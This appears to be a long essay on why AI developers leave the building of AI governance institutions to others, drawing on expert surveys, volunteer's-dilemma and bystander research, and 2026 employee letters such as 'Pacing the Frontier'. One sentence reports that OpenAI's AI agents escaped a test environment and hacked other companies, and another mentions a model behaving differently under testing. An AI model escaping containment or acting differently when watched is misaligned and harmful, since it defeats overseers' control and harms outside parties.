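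In a survey of AI experts, 56 percent were more concerned that the US government would not go far enough in regulating the use of AI than that it would go too far. In a separate survey of 5,410 American adults, 58 percent gave the same answer, so expertise seems to make little difference on this question.

The question was about the *use* of AI. An expert who wants rules for employers that screen job applicants with AI would give the same answer as one who wants the government to license the training of frontier models. Respondents also did not have to support any particular law or accept its downsides.

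The report's chapter on regulation, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), adds that 53 percent of the experts had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Fifty-five percent had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use it responsibly. A majority feared too little regulation and a majority doubted the government, but the overlap between these groups could be as small as 9 percent of the sample.

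Those who hold both opinions have in effect noticed a shortage of governance capacity. Some might conclude that the government needs people like them and apply for a job there, while others might decide that the effort would be wasted. Pew's figures don't distinguish between these two groups.

The UCL survey was more specific because it described actual rules for training data. Only a quarter of its respondents thought that AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Over 65 percent wanted some constraint, either the creator's permission or a way to opt out. Requiring explicit permission would make work harder for industry researchers' own employers, but 43 percent of these researchers supported it, which is not significantly different from the 47 percent of academics who did.

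Opinion was more divided on speed. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), four in ten of the UCL respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29 percent agreed. Half the sample thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that these researchers were much more likely to favour speed. That belief could discourage people from working on institutions if they take it to mean that nobody can influence the outcome, but people can also think a technology is inevitable and care a great deal about the rules that will govern it.

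### Trust in institutions before ChatGPT

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked 524 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences whom they trusted to shape AI in the public interest. Respondents placed high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook.

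The organisations that researchers trusted most had little power over AI. A scientific association can publish a code of conduct but cannot order a company to delay a product, and an international organisation depends on its member states. Trust in such bodies is a reason to want them to have more authority. It is also easy to express, since a respondent can trust an international organisation to look after AI without thinking about who would staff it.

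Zhang and colleagues also found that most respondents thought machine learning institutions should review research for potential harms before publication. This is a modest form of governance that needs no legislature, and scientists already do similar work in peer review, usually unpaid. Of all the opinions in these surveys, support for prepublication review comes closest to support for an institution that researchers would have to run themselves. But respondents could agree that institutions should conduct reviews without being willing to do the reviewing.

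The respondents were also overwhelmingly opposed to researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Zhang and colleagues mention researchers' work, advocacy and choice of employer in explaining why their attitudes matter. Researchers who refuse to build a weapon contribute to governance and may lose their job, but other people remain free to build it unless advocacy eventually produces a rule against it.

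This survey found moderate trust in Western companies, while Pew found that 55 percent of experts lacked confidence in US companies. The difference does not establish a trend, because the surveys used different samples and scales and Pew asked about US companies in general.

### Three answers that are easy to confuse

The surveys' main results look like pieces of one attitude, but each question asked for something different.

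| Survey | What respondents judged | Result | What agreeing asks of a respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Whether creators should be held responsible for AI's real-world impacts | Two thirds agreed | To accept blame or liability, if the respondent is a creator |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | How responsible each kind of actor is for addressing a risk | Median of 4 or 5 for general-purpose developers and governance actors on nearly every risk | Usually nothing, since most were rating others |
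| McClain and colleagues | Whether the US government will regulate AI's use too much or too little | 56 percent feared too little | To hold an opinion about government |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether machine learning institutions should review research before publication | Most agreed | To submit to review, and perhaps to do some |

Agreeing to be held responsible, wanting regulation and being willing to help build it are separate attitudes, and a person can have any one without the others. An engineer may think that creators should pay for the harm they cause but oppose a new regulator because she believes the courts can handle it. Her colleague may want strict regulation of people who misuse AI but reject any liability for those who make it. A third engineer might fear that the government will go too far, and for that reason spend a year on a standards committee to keep the rules workable.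 Pew would have counted him among the opponents of more regulation, although he is the only one of the three who has worked on the rules.

A survey could measure willingness by asking researchers about giving up time or pay. It could ask whether they would spend six months at a public testing institute on a civil servant's salary, or how many hours they spent last year answering officials' technical questions. The second question is better because it asks about something that has already happened. With either question, the survey could also identify practical obstacles by asking those who said no, or reported no hours, whether their employer would have allowed it.

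At the end of its questionnaire, Pew asked its experts whether they would take part in an online interview about AI, after telling them the length and pay. Fifty-seven percent said yes. The interviews took about half an hour and paid $100. The figure is mildly encouraging, since an hour with a legislator's staff would not take much more effort, but drafting a testing standard is very different from discussing one's opinions for a fee.

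### Who answered

Few of the people invited to these surveys replied. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which matches the share of invitees who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analysed were about 4 percent of the invitations. The two thirds who thought creators should be responsible were therefore about 2,800 of the nearly 100,000 people the team contacted.

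Researchers who answered the survey probably differ from those who did not, because someone who finds questions about values and responsibility tedious would probably delete the invitation. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative. This bias probably raises the share who accept responsibility. It also makes the small number who mentioned regulation more telling, because even people interested enough to answer seldom thought of it first.

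Pew Research Center got a 12 percent response rate. Its first invitations drew so few answers that it waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the email, and tested a $25 gift card before offering one to everyone it invited. The payment may have attracted some people with no special interest in the topic, which would make the sample more representative. Pew still treats the results as representing only the experts who replied, because there is no reliable count of all AI experts to weight them against.

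Selection affected the Delphi study differently. Of the 272 experts who took part, 163 came from 826 tracked invitations. The remaining 109 or so nominated themselves through a public form or were recruited through professional networks. The study acknowledges that volunteers may worry about AI more than other experts do. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

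The surveys heavily overrepresent academics if the aim is to learn about the people who build the most capable systems. Two thirds of Pew's experts worked at universities, and 21 percent, or a little over 200 people, worked at private companies of all kinds. Forty percent of the sample were students. In the UCL survey, 23 percent of respondents came from industry or government.

University and company researchers differ more on some questions than on others. Sixty percent of Pew's university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those who worked for companies, but the two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate. In the UCL survey, company researchers were more likely than academics to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks, but the two groups differed little on training data.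 Sector seems to matter most when a question concerns the respondent's own employer. Questions about helping to build a regulator would fall into this category, since the regulator would supervise that employer.

The surveys' dates also limit what they show about researchers' current views. The UCL and Pew surveys took place in 2024, and Tech Brew notes that the UCL fieldwork came before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Pew finished its survey before that year's US elections changed the administration whose regulation it had asked about. Even the Delphi panel gave its last ratings five months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers may have since become more willing to work on institutions, or more convinced that they aren't able to do so.

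Staff at frontier AI companies are the hardest group to reach. O'Donovan and colleagues expect reaching them to get harder as research moves into companies with reasons to be secretive. They and Pew found respondents through papers and conferences, so neither survey could have invited an engineer at a frontier company who had published nothing since 2020 and spoken at no conference. Public letters show the views only of employees who were willing to sign them.

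## Theory and experiments on why shared tasks go undone

People who all want a task done can still leave it undone, even if none of them is lazy or insincere. Economists have studied this with games played for money, and psychologists with staged emergencies. Most of their subjects were students or passers-by, so the results apply to AI developers only by analogy, though one experiment recruited computer programmers.

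### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models a task that needs only one person. Each of n people decides whether to act without knowing what the others will do. If anyone acts, everybody gains b, and each person who acts loses a smaller amount, c. If nobody acts, nobody gains anything.

Suppose developers at several companies notice the same gap in a draft testing standard, and one letter to the standards body would close it. Writing the letter would take an evening and perhaps lead to an awkward talk with a manager. Each developer would rather write it than live with the gap, but would prefer that somebody else write it.

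A developer should write if nobody else will, but not otherwise. The group does best when exactly one person writes, but the game has no rule for choosing that person. If the developers are all in the same position and cannot agree on a volunteer, game theorists look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone acts with the same probability and nobody could do better by changing theirs.

Let q be the chance that any one person abstains. Acting is worth b − c for certain. Abstaining is worth b unless the other n − 1 people all abstain too, which happens with probability q^(n−1), so on average it is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)). People will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to them. Setting the two equal gives q^(n−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The task fails when all n people abstain, which happens with probability q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

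The table works this out for a cheap task, which costs a tenth of the benefit, and an expensive one, which costs eight tenths.

| People in the group | Cheap task: each person acts | Cheap task: nobody acts | Expensive task: each person acts | Expensive task: nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 20% | 64% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% | 2% | 78% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 80% |

As the group grows, the chance of failure rises towards c/b but never passes it. Going from 10 people to 100 adds only about two percentage points to the risk. Making the task eight times as burdensome raises the risk for ten people from 8 percent to 78. If developers behaved like this, giving them paid time for policy work would reduce the risk far more than asking fewer of them to do it. Naming one person would work better still, because someone who knows nobody else will act always gains by acting.

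The equilibrium is also wasteful. Acting and abstaining are worth the same, so each person can expect only b − c, the payoff from doing the job themselves. If a hundred people each stand to gain 10 euros from a task that costs one person 1 euro to do, they can expect 900 euros in total, compared with 999 if they had agreed on a volunteer.

### What people do when they play it

People volunteer more often than the equilibrium implies. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once, for a benefit of 10 euros and at a cost of either 5 or 8 euros. In the group of about a hundred with the lower cost, the equilibrium volunteering rate was below 1 percent, but 21 percent volunteered. Every group of fifteen or more had at least one volunteer. The failures were in the groups of three, of which 67 percent had a volunteer at the lower cost and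 41 percent at the higher. She ran only one group of about a hundred at each cost, so the volunteering rates are stronger evidence than the fact that every large group had a volunteer.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But according to Kopányi-Peuker, the larger groups were more likely to have a volunteer, which contradicts the theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith's players had twenty rounds to learn the game, so inexperience is a poor explanation.

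Some people like to be the one who acts. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave 10 dollars to everyone in a group except one unlucky member. If anyone else gave up a small sum, either 1 dollar or 4, the unlucky member would receive as much as the volunteer had left. Players had thirty seconds to volunteer, and only the first to do so paid. Between 15 and 36 percent volunteered at the first possible instant, depending on the cost and on whether the experimenters announced who had paid. Volunteering that early makes sense only for someone who would rather pay than let another person pay.

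Another 15 to 38 percent were "last-resort types", willing to pay if nobody else would. Between 17 and 42 percent refused even when they were the only person who could help. Both groups might leave a task to others, but the last-resort types would step in once they could see that nobody else was going to.

Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84 percent of the groups found one, but roughly two thirds of those did so in the last moments. The players could see how much time was left, but developers waiting for one another to help build a regulator have no agreed deadline. According to the Collingridge dilemma, the technology also gets harder to steer while they wait.

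### Where building institutions differs

One letter may correct a standard, but a public testing institute needs dozens of skilled people for years. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that their eager minority is enough to overcome free-riding unless a task needs widespread participation. If each of a hundred people acts with the 2 percent probability in the table, the chance that five or more act is only about 8 percent.

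People would choose differently if they knew that a task needed five volunteers. In an older study that Kopányi-Peuker reviews, students were more willing to contribute when the task required more volunteers, though the questions were hypothetical and no money was at stake. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) replaces the fixed cost of volunteering in Diekmann's model with one that falls as more people volunteer. If that cost is low enough to begin with, a larger group can be more likely to succeed. The cost may well fall in the same way for developers, since a manager can more easily punish one engineer who advises a regulator than fifty who do.

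Diekmann's players are interchangeable, but in AI governance some people can contribute more than others. An engineer who has watched a frontier model behave differently under testing can give a regulator information that a hundred outside volunteers could not. For some tasks, then, very few people could act, which should make it more likely that someone does, provided those people know how few they are.

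The volunteer's dilemma fits worst when the contribution is a company's decision to slow down. Such a decision is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Suppose two AI companies each think it best to race while the other slows, next best for both to slow, worse for both to race, and worst of all to slow alone. Racing wins the market if the rival slows and avoids falling behind if the rival races, so both race and end up with an outcome they like less than slowing together. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all contributed, but each does better by leaving it to others. A company that learns its rival won't slow down has a reason to keep racing, whereas a player in the volunteer's dilemma who learns that nobody else will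 act has a reason to step in.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the prisoner's dilemma to frontier AI companies in July 2026, after more than 1,200 employees had signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. The signers wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". According to Fortune (2026), they also wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately limit the speed of progress across the frontier. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a debate inside OpenAI over how fast the race could safely go. Such concerns do not by themselves end the dilemma, because a company that slows down alone still falls behind its competitors.

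The dilemma does not always hold, because a company can gain by pausing training even if others do not when its own security or reputation is at risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused its training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that frontier AI companies pause when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities, and it describes four versions of this scheme. The first relies on public pressure and the second on an agreement among the companies. In the third, one auditor tests every company's models, and in the fourth, the law requires testing and pausing. An auditor or a law would change what each company expects its rivals to do, but someone has to create the auditor or pass the law.

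A company gives up much less by helping to build the institutions that govern AI than by slowing down. Lending an engineer to a testing institute for six months hardly delays its next model, and a rule that binds every company leaves none of them behind. A company may therefore have a good excuse for not slowing down alone but a poor one for not helping to write a rule that would slow everyone. Its excuse for not helping is better if it expects the rule to bind it but not its foreign rivals.

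### Bystanders

Diekmann connected his model with psychologists' work on diffusion of responsibility. That work, which includes some famous experiments, began in response to newspaper reports that 38 neighbours had watched a murder in New York in 1964 and done nothing. Later research found no evidence for so many passive witnesses.

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. Each student then heard a recording of a supposed participant choking and begging for help in what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Some students believed they alone could hear it, while others believed one or four more people were listening. They could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing.

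In Darley and Latané's experiment, 85 percent of the students who thought they were the only listener went for help before the victim's microphone cut out, about two minutes after his speech began. This fell to 62 percent among students who thought there was one other listener and 31 percent among those who thought there were four. Average response times rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still trying to decide whether to help and had not decided against it. Students also said that the other listeners had made no difference to them, even though fewer students went for help when they thought more people were listening. This is a reason to doubt the explanations that people, including AI developers, give in interviews for why they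 did not act.

The victim's chance of getting help was higher than each listener's 31 percent chance of helping, because any of the five could respond. Darley and Latané give the chance that at least one person helps as 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is each person's chance of helping and n is the number of listeners. With the percentages from the experiment, this comes to about 85 percent by the end of the seizure for one, two or five listeners. Help came more slowly in the larger groups, though. After 45 seconds, a lone bystander had about a 50 percent chance of having helped, while nobody in the groups of five had done so.

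Later work confirmed the effect on individuals and found limits to it. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest amount. The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies and when the bystanders knew one another. In an experiment by Fischer's team, reported by the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man turn violent towards a woman. When the man was slightly built, 50 percent of lone participants went to help her, but only 6 percent of those with company did. When he was large and strong, and the danger therefore greater, the figures were 44 and 40 percent.

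Bystanders often help outside the laboratory. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened, and each extra bystander raised the odds of someone helping by about 10 percent. The researchers counted calming gestures as help and treated everyone except the two main opponents as bystanders, including any friends. Many of these interventions were therefore easier than stepping into a knife fight between strangers. Even so, the footage makes it hard to believe that crowds generally stand and watch.

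*A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of such studies, concludes that getting bystanders to intervene is not the main problem in serious emergencies, and that calming a conflict depends on how many of them join in and how well they coordinate.

The need for a regulator is rarely as obvious as a fight in the street, and a developer who steps forward risks a career or a friendship with a manager rather than injury. Fischer and colleagues found the bystander effect stronger under these conditions. But many developers know one another, which should weaken the effect. If the comparison holds, developers should be slow to help in ordinary months and readier after an alarming incident, when there is least time to design an institution well.

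### Telling programmers whose job it is

Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, came close to testing the "somebody else's job" attitude directly. They randomly assigned 263 computer programmers in the United States to read one of two short texts. According to the first, leading experts agree that a programmer's role is mainly technical, and that preventing bias in AI is up to specialised teams, governments, companies and managers. According to the second, the experts agree that programmers share this responsibility with all of those groups.

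The programmers then rated nine statements about what they would do, such as speaking up for minority groups who face discrimination. The researchers call this "moral imagination", by which they mean anticipating harm to people designers tend to overlook, though the statements measured intentions to correct bias. Programmers who had read that the responsibility was partly theirs averaged 5.36 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 4.72 for the others.

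All of the difference came from programmers who cared less about equality between social groups. They averaged 3.71 after the first text and 5.02 after the second. The more egalitarian programmers scored about 5.7 after either text, so the message made little difference to people who already wanted to act.

Román Almánzar and colleagues conclude that emphasising responsibility raises programmers' intentions, but no group in their study read a neutral text. The difference between the groups could equally have arisen because the first text lowered intentions by suggesting that programmers need not care. Each text also appealed to expert opinion and made several claims at once, including whether autonomous systems could themselves be responsible. The programmers answered minutes after reading, and their answers required no sacrifice from them.

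The result still bears on diffusion of responsibility, because scores were higher even though the second text named governments and companies as well as programmers. People may be discouraged less by knowing that others are responsible than by believing that they themselves are not. But the questions were about correcting bias, not helping to build institutions.

### Rival explanations

At least five things could explain why developers leave institution-building to others: diffusion of responsibility, the time and money required, specialisation, lack of power, and mistaken beliefs about what colleagues think. It is hard to tell which explanation is right by watching developers, because an engineer might ignore a government consultation for any of these reasons. A public testing institute could distinguish between them with an experiment, asking randomly chosen developers to spend a week reviewing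 a draft safety test and varying one feature of the request at a time.

To test for diffusion of responsibility, the institute could tell each developer in one group that it had asked no one else, and each developer in a second group that it had asked five hundred people. If responsibility diffuses, a smaller share of the second group should agree. The classic experiments support diffusion as an explanation for why strangers fail to help in sudden emergencies, a situation quite different from a professional receiving a written request.

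If cost deters people, more of them should accept when the institute pays for the week and obtains their employer's permission. In the experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues, raising the price of helping from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the share who refused even when nobody else could help. Kopányi-Peuker found a clear effect of cost only in groups of three, but even the lower cost in her experiment was half the benefit.

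Under specialisation, developers leave policy to people trained for it, much as they would leave a contract to a lawyer. We would then expect them to agree to check whether a test measures what it is supposed to, but decline to draft the legal text around it, even if both tasks take a week. The engineering mindset could produce the same behaviour, so the institute would have to ask those who declined whether they felt unqualified or bored. In one version of Darley and Latané's experiment, five students heard that the other listener had worked in a hospital emergency ward. All five still went for help, but the sample is very small. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) analysed 27 interviews with AI professionals and found that some had little awareness of, or contact with, accountability standards. Specialisation could easily produce that result, although the interviews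 were about answering for harm rather than building institutions.

The volunteer's dilemma assumes that a volunteer always succeeds, so it leaves out developers who refuse because they think officials or their own executives will ignore them. To test for this reason, the institute could promise some developers that it would not adopt the test until it had answered their objections in public. If more of them agreed than developers offered the same pay and hours without the promise, the expectation of being ignored had been holding some of them back. The promise might sway the Australian practitioners who saw clients and executives as setting the terms of their work, but researchers who choose their own projects probably would not need it.

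Finally, each developer may mistake the others' silence for indifference, as Nathan and Hyams suggested. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a study of AI agents, reviews the evidence of it in people, including American students who overestimated how comfortable their peers were with heavy drinking. It reports that just revealing what people privately think has changed behaviour quickly, which suggests that mistaken beliefs about others were sustaining the old behaviour.

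AI researchers can misjudge what their colleagues believe. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked 327 researchers in natural language processing for their own opinions and for a guess at their colleagues'. On average, respondents guessed that 47 percent would agree that larger versions of existing methods could solve any important problem in the field, but only 17 percent did. Two thirds thought that most of the field's research was of dubious scientific value, 19 percentage points more than respondents predicted, perhaps because critics kept quiet in public. But respondents judged fairly well how divided their colleagues were over artificial general intelligence. About 5 percent of eligible researchers responded, many of them through Twitter, so some of the errors may reflect who answered.

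Telling developers how many others are willing to help would show whether mistaken beliefs or diffusion of responsibility was holding them back. Suppose a survey found that 40 percent of developers would spend a week on the draft test, when most had guessed 10 percent. The institute could share this result with half of the developers it approached. If developers had been holding back because they thought no one else was willing, those told the result should be more likely to agree than the rest. If they had been relying on others to do the work, those told should be less likely to agree, because they would have more reason to expect others to do it.

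## What employees of AI companies have done together

On 28 July 2026, a group of 1,134 employees of competing AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter requesting institutions that did not yet exist. Many work at the frontier companies that surveys have had the most trouble reaching. The letter is also a good test of the "somebody else's job" remark, because the signatories agree that the work needs doing and ask a government to support it.

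### What the signatories requested

The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which means having AI systems design better ones. Progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the missing technical and governance tools for slowing all the companies together.

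They call deliberate control of AI's speed "pacing". They did not ask anyone to begin it now, name an agency, treaty or budget, or specify the level of danger at which it should start.

If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of new models, each would want to check that the other's companies were complying, and both would need a body with authority to act if they were not. Research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, might help with the checking. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that MIRI's research indicates outsiders can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if the company reports enough information. An inspector might use this to test whether a company had run the computation it declared.

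Because the request was only for the option to slow down, people who disagree about slowing down could all sign. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), contains the first day's list of signatories and their 70 comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing "could do more harm than good" if done carelessly, but signed because he would rather see a planned attempt than one improvised in a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the current pace is dangerous yet. David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, fears every path he can see that lacks a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

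### Who signed

The letter had 1,224 signatories the next day, according to Mowshowitz, and 1,324 in early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. About six in seven of those people had signed on the first day, so the organisers had probably done most of their recruiting in private. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

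The list that akrolsmir saved includes 533 signatories who worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Some were not developers, such as a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic.

Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, estimated that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google and DeepMind's. These shares are rough because Trask took workforce sizes from LinkedIn, where job information is self-reported and may be out of date. He also counted signatories by searching the letter's web page for company names, which can also appear in comments.

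Trask calculated Google's share, 1.9 percent, by dividing its signatories by 10,219 people, a small fraction of Google's workforce. But the signatories include people from Google Cloud and other divisions. If 10,219 is DeepMind's headcount, fewer than 1.9 percent of DeepMind's staff signed.

The estimates also count a salesperson and a chief scientist equally. Mowshowitz thinks that far more than 4 percent of the best-known researchers signed the letter, which matters for judging what the most influential people believe. The great majority of employees did not sign, and nobody knows why. They may have disagreed with the letter, heard about it late, worried about how their managers would react, or thought a thousand names were enough.

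### The companies' part in it

Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed this letter, although employee letters usually put pressure on an employer. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording. The word "pacing" came from Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who signed the letter, according to a later letter she wrote with two colleagues.

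OpenAI engineers who signed were therefore agreeing with their employer. Signing may have taken more courage at Meta. On the day its chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

The companies' support made the request harder for officials to dismiss as the view of a few dissidents, but it also makes the letter weaker evidence of what employees would have written on their own. The letter does not commit any AI company to share information with the proposed effort, lend it staff or obey any resulting limits. OpenAI said in its endorsement that it hoped "to contribute to work led by the U.S. government", but did not say how.

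### Accepting the job or passing it on

The letter can be read as developers accepting responsibility for institutions, since they saw that something was missing and told a government with the power to help create it. But it can also be read as a thousand signers saying that creating it is somebody else's job.

The text allows both, since asking a government to "support" an effort does not specify who will do the work. Signatories' reasons for turning to government are more informative. Vie McCoy of OpenAI welcomed a letter that asked government to do what labs cannot do alone. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wants democratic processes, rather than individual labs, to decide how fast AI progresses. Stephanie Chan of Google mentioned antitrust law, which can prohibit competitors from agreeing to hold back a product.

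An agreement among the companies would lack democratic approval and might be illegal, which are good reasons to leave legal authority to the state. But an engineer does not need democratic approval to work out how an inspector could verify a training run, and antitrust law does not obviously prevent her from doing so.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms "voluntarily, even before the USG gets involved". No one else in the first 70 comments asked AI companies to do this. Several others wrote that "we" must build the tools, where "we" could mean the writer, the industry or humanity. Nobody offered to do a specific piece of work, though people explaining why they signed a letter have little reason to describe their plans.

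Other comments suggest why a developer might hesitate to do more. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI is "firmly opposed to regulatory capture", and anyone who shares that worry could reasonably want AI companies kept out of the drafting. Joshua Achiam, who used to lead OpenAI's work on mission alignment, does not know what form the tools should take. Officials probably know even less, so his uncertainty is a reason for people like him to work on the design.

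Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, complained, "It is their company. They could just stop." An ordinary engineer cannot stop her company, so the complaint has little force against her. It applies more to Amodei, who can direct staff to work on pacing tools even if competition keeps him from slowing down alone.

Nate Soares of MIRI made a more detailed criticism, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Soares welcomed the clear request for help and the admission that automated research could get out of control, but thought the signatories had otherwise played down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a modest or an overwhelming chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once. A joint statement from those engineers that began with the prospect of better commutes would not, in his view, reflect well on them. He would have written that society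 may need the option to *stop* before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

Mowshowitz replied that many people would not have signed the letter if it had used the word "stop". Soares also read the phrase about building on existing efforts to monitor new models as pretending that someone had the problem under control. Mowshowitz thought the phrase was meant to interest the White House by linking the request to the White House's existing policy.

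Soares's criticism matters because a government can't build a suitable institution without knowing what it is for. An official who reads about "emerging risks" might set up an office to handle hacking, when many signatories meant the loss of human control over AI. The comments are plainer. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build systems smarter than humans without knowing how to control them or having international governance in place. An anonymous colleague wrote that politicians still suspect AI's capabilities are marketing, while people inside the companies debate whether AI will advance itself beyond their control in two years or four.

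The signatories thus partly met their duty to inform. Judging by the text alone, they came closer to passing on the job of building institutions than to accepting it, because they asked for no work from themselves or their employers.

### What other employee letters sought

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the "right to warn" letter in 2024, six of them anonymously. According to The Hill, they asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risks, and to support a culture of open criticism. The South China Morning Post reported in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* that they also wanted protection from retaliation.

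These employees argued that until there was "effective government oversight", staff were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable. For that reason, they asked for protection while they did part of a regulator's job, but creating a regulator was not their main demand.

More than a thousand Amazon employees signed an open letter in November 2025 objecting to the speed of the company's AI expansion. They wanted Amazon to run its data centres on clean energy and to keep its AI out of surveillance and mass deportation. They also proposed working groups in which employees below management level would help decide how Amazon used AI. Only this last proposal would create a new institution, which would operate inside a single company and have no public authority.

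Employees of Google and OpenAI wrote the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" in early 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of AI. They urged their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. The request was about company policy, so even if the leaders had agreed, the limits would have lasted only as long as the companies chose to keep them.

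Of the four letters, only Pacing the Frontier mainly asks for new public institutions. It was also the easiest for employers to accept, because the other three asked them to give something up.

### What a signature costs

Employees who sign a letter risk having a manager or future employer hold it against them. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed Pacing the Frontier, which reduced that risk for most of its signatories. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, and many of them worked at those two companies.

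A commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought that employee letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023 and threatened to resign. The signatories of Pacing the Frontier made no threat, and they addressed a government that does not depend on them as OpenAI depended on its staff. Another commenter, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, thought such letters very useful because officials know they cannot judge what matters in AI, and a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

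A named signature is good evidence that someone holds an opinion and is willing to let colleagues know it. Signing can itself have consequences if developers have been mistaking one another's silence for indifference. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in different labs, and in both the United States and China, see that the others also want to slow down. Schulman signed partly to create "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary.

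A signature is much poorer evidence that the person would give up time or money, but some employees have given money.

*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on US elections. This one supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules for frontier AI companies, and its founders intended it partly to counter a political network backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reported that OpenAI staff also gave money to help Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate whom Brockman opposed and who defended states' right to regulate AI safety.

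Mission Local reported that 45 Anthropic employees gave Bores a total of $254,000, and that five gave a total of $2.2 million to a group that funded a committee supporting him. At least two of the five, Nicholas Joseph and Jan Leike, also signed Pacing the Frontier.

These donations came before the letter, so it did not prompt them. They help to elect legislators who might create institutions, and they cost far more than a signature. But it is hard to tell from them how much the donors sacrificed. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, puts pay packages for the most sought-after researchers in the hundreds of millions of dollars. For someone paid that much, spending six months on loan to a public testing institute might be a greater sacrifice than donating.

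### What the government has done since

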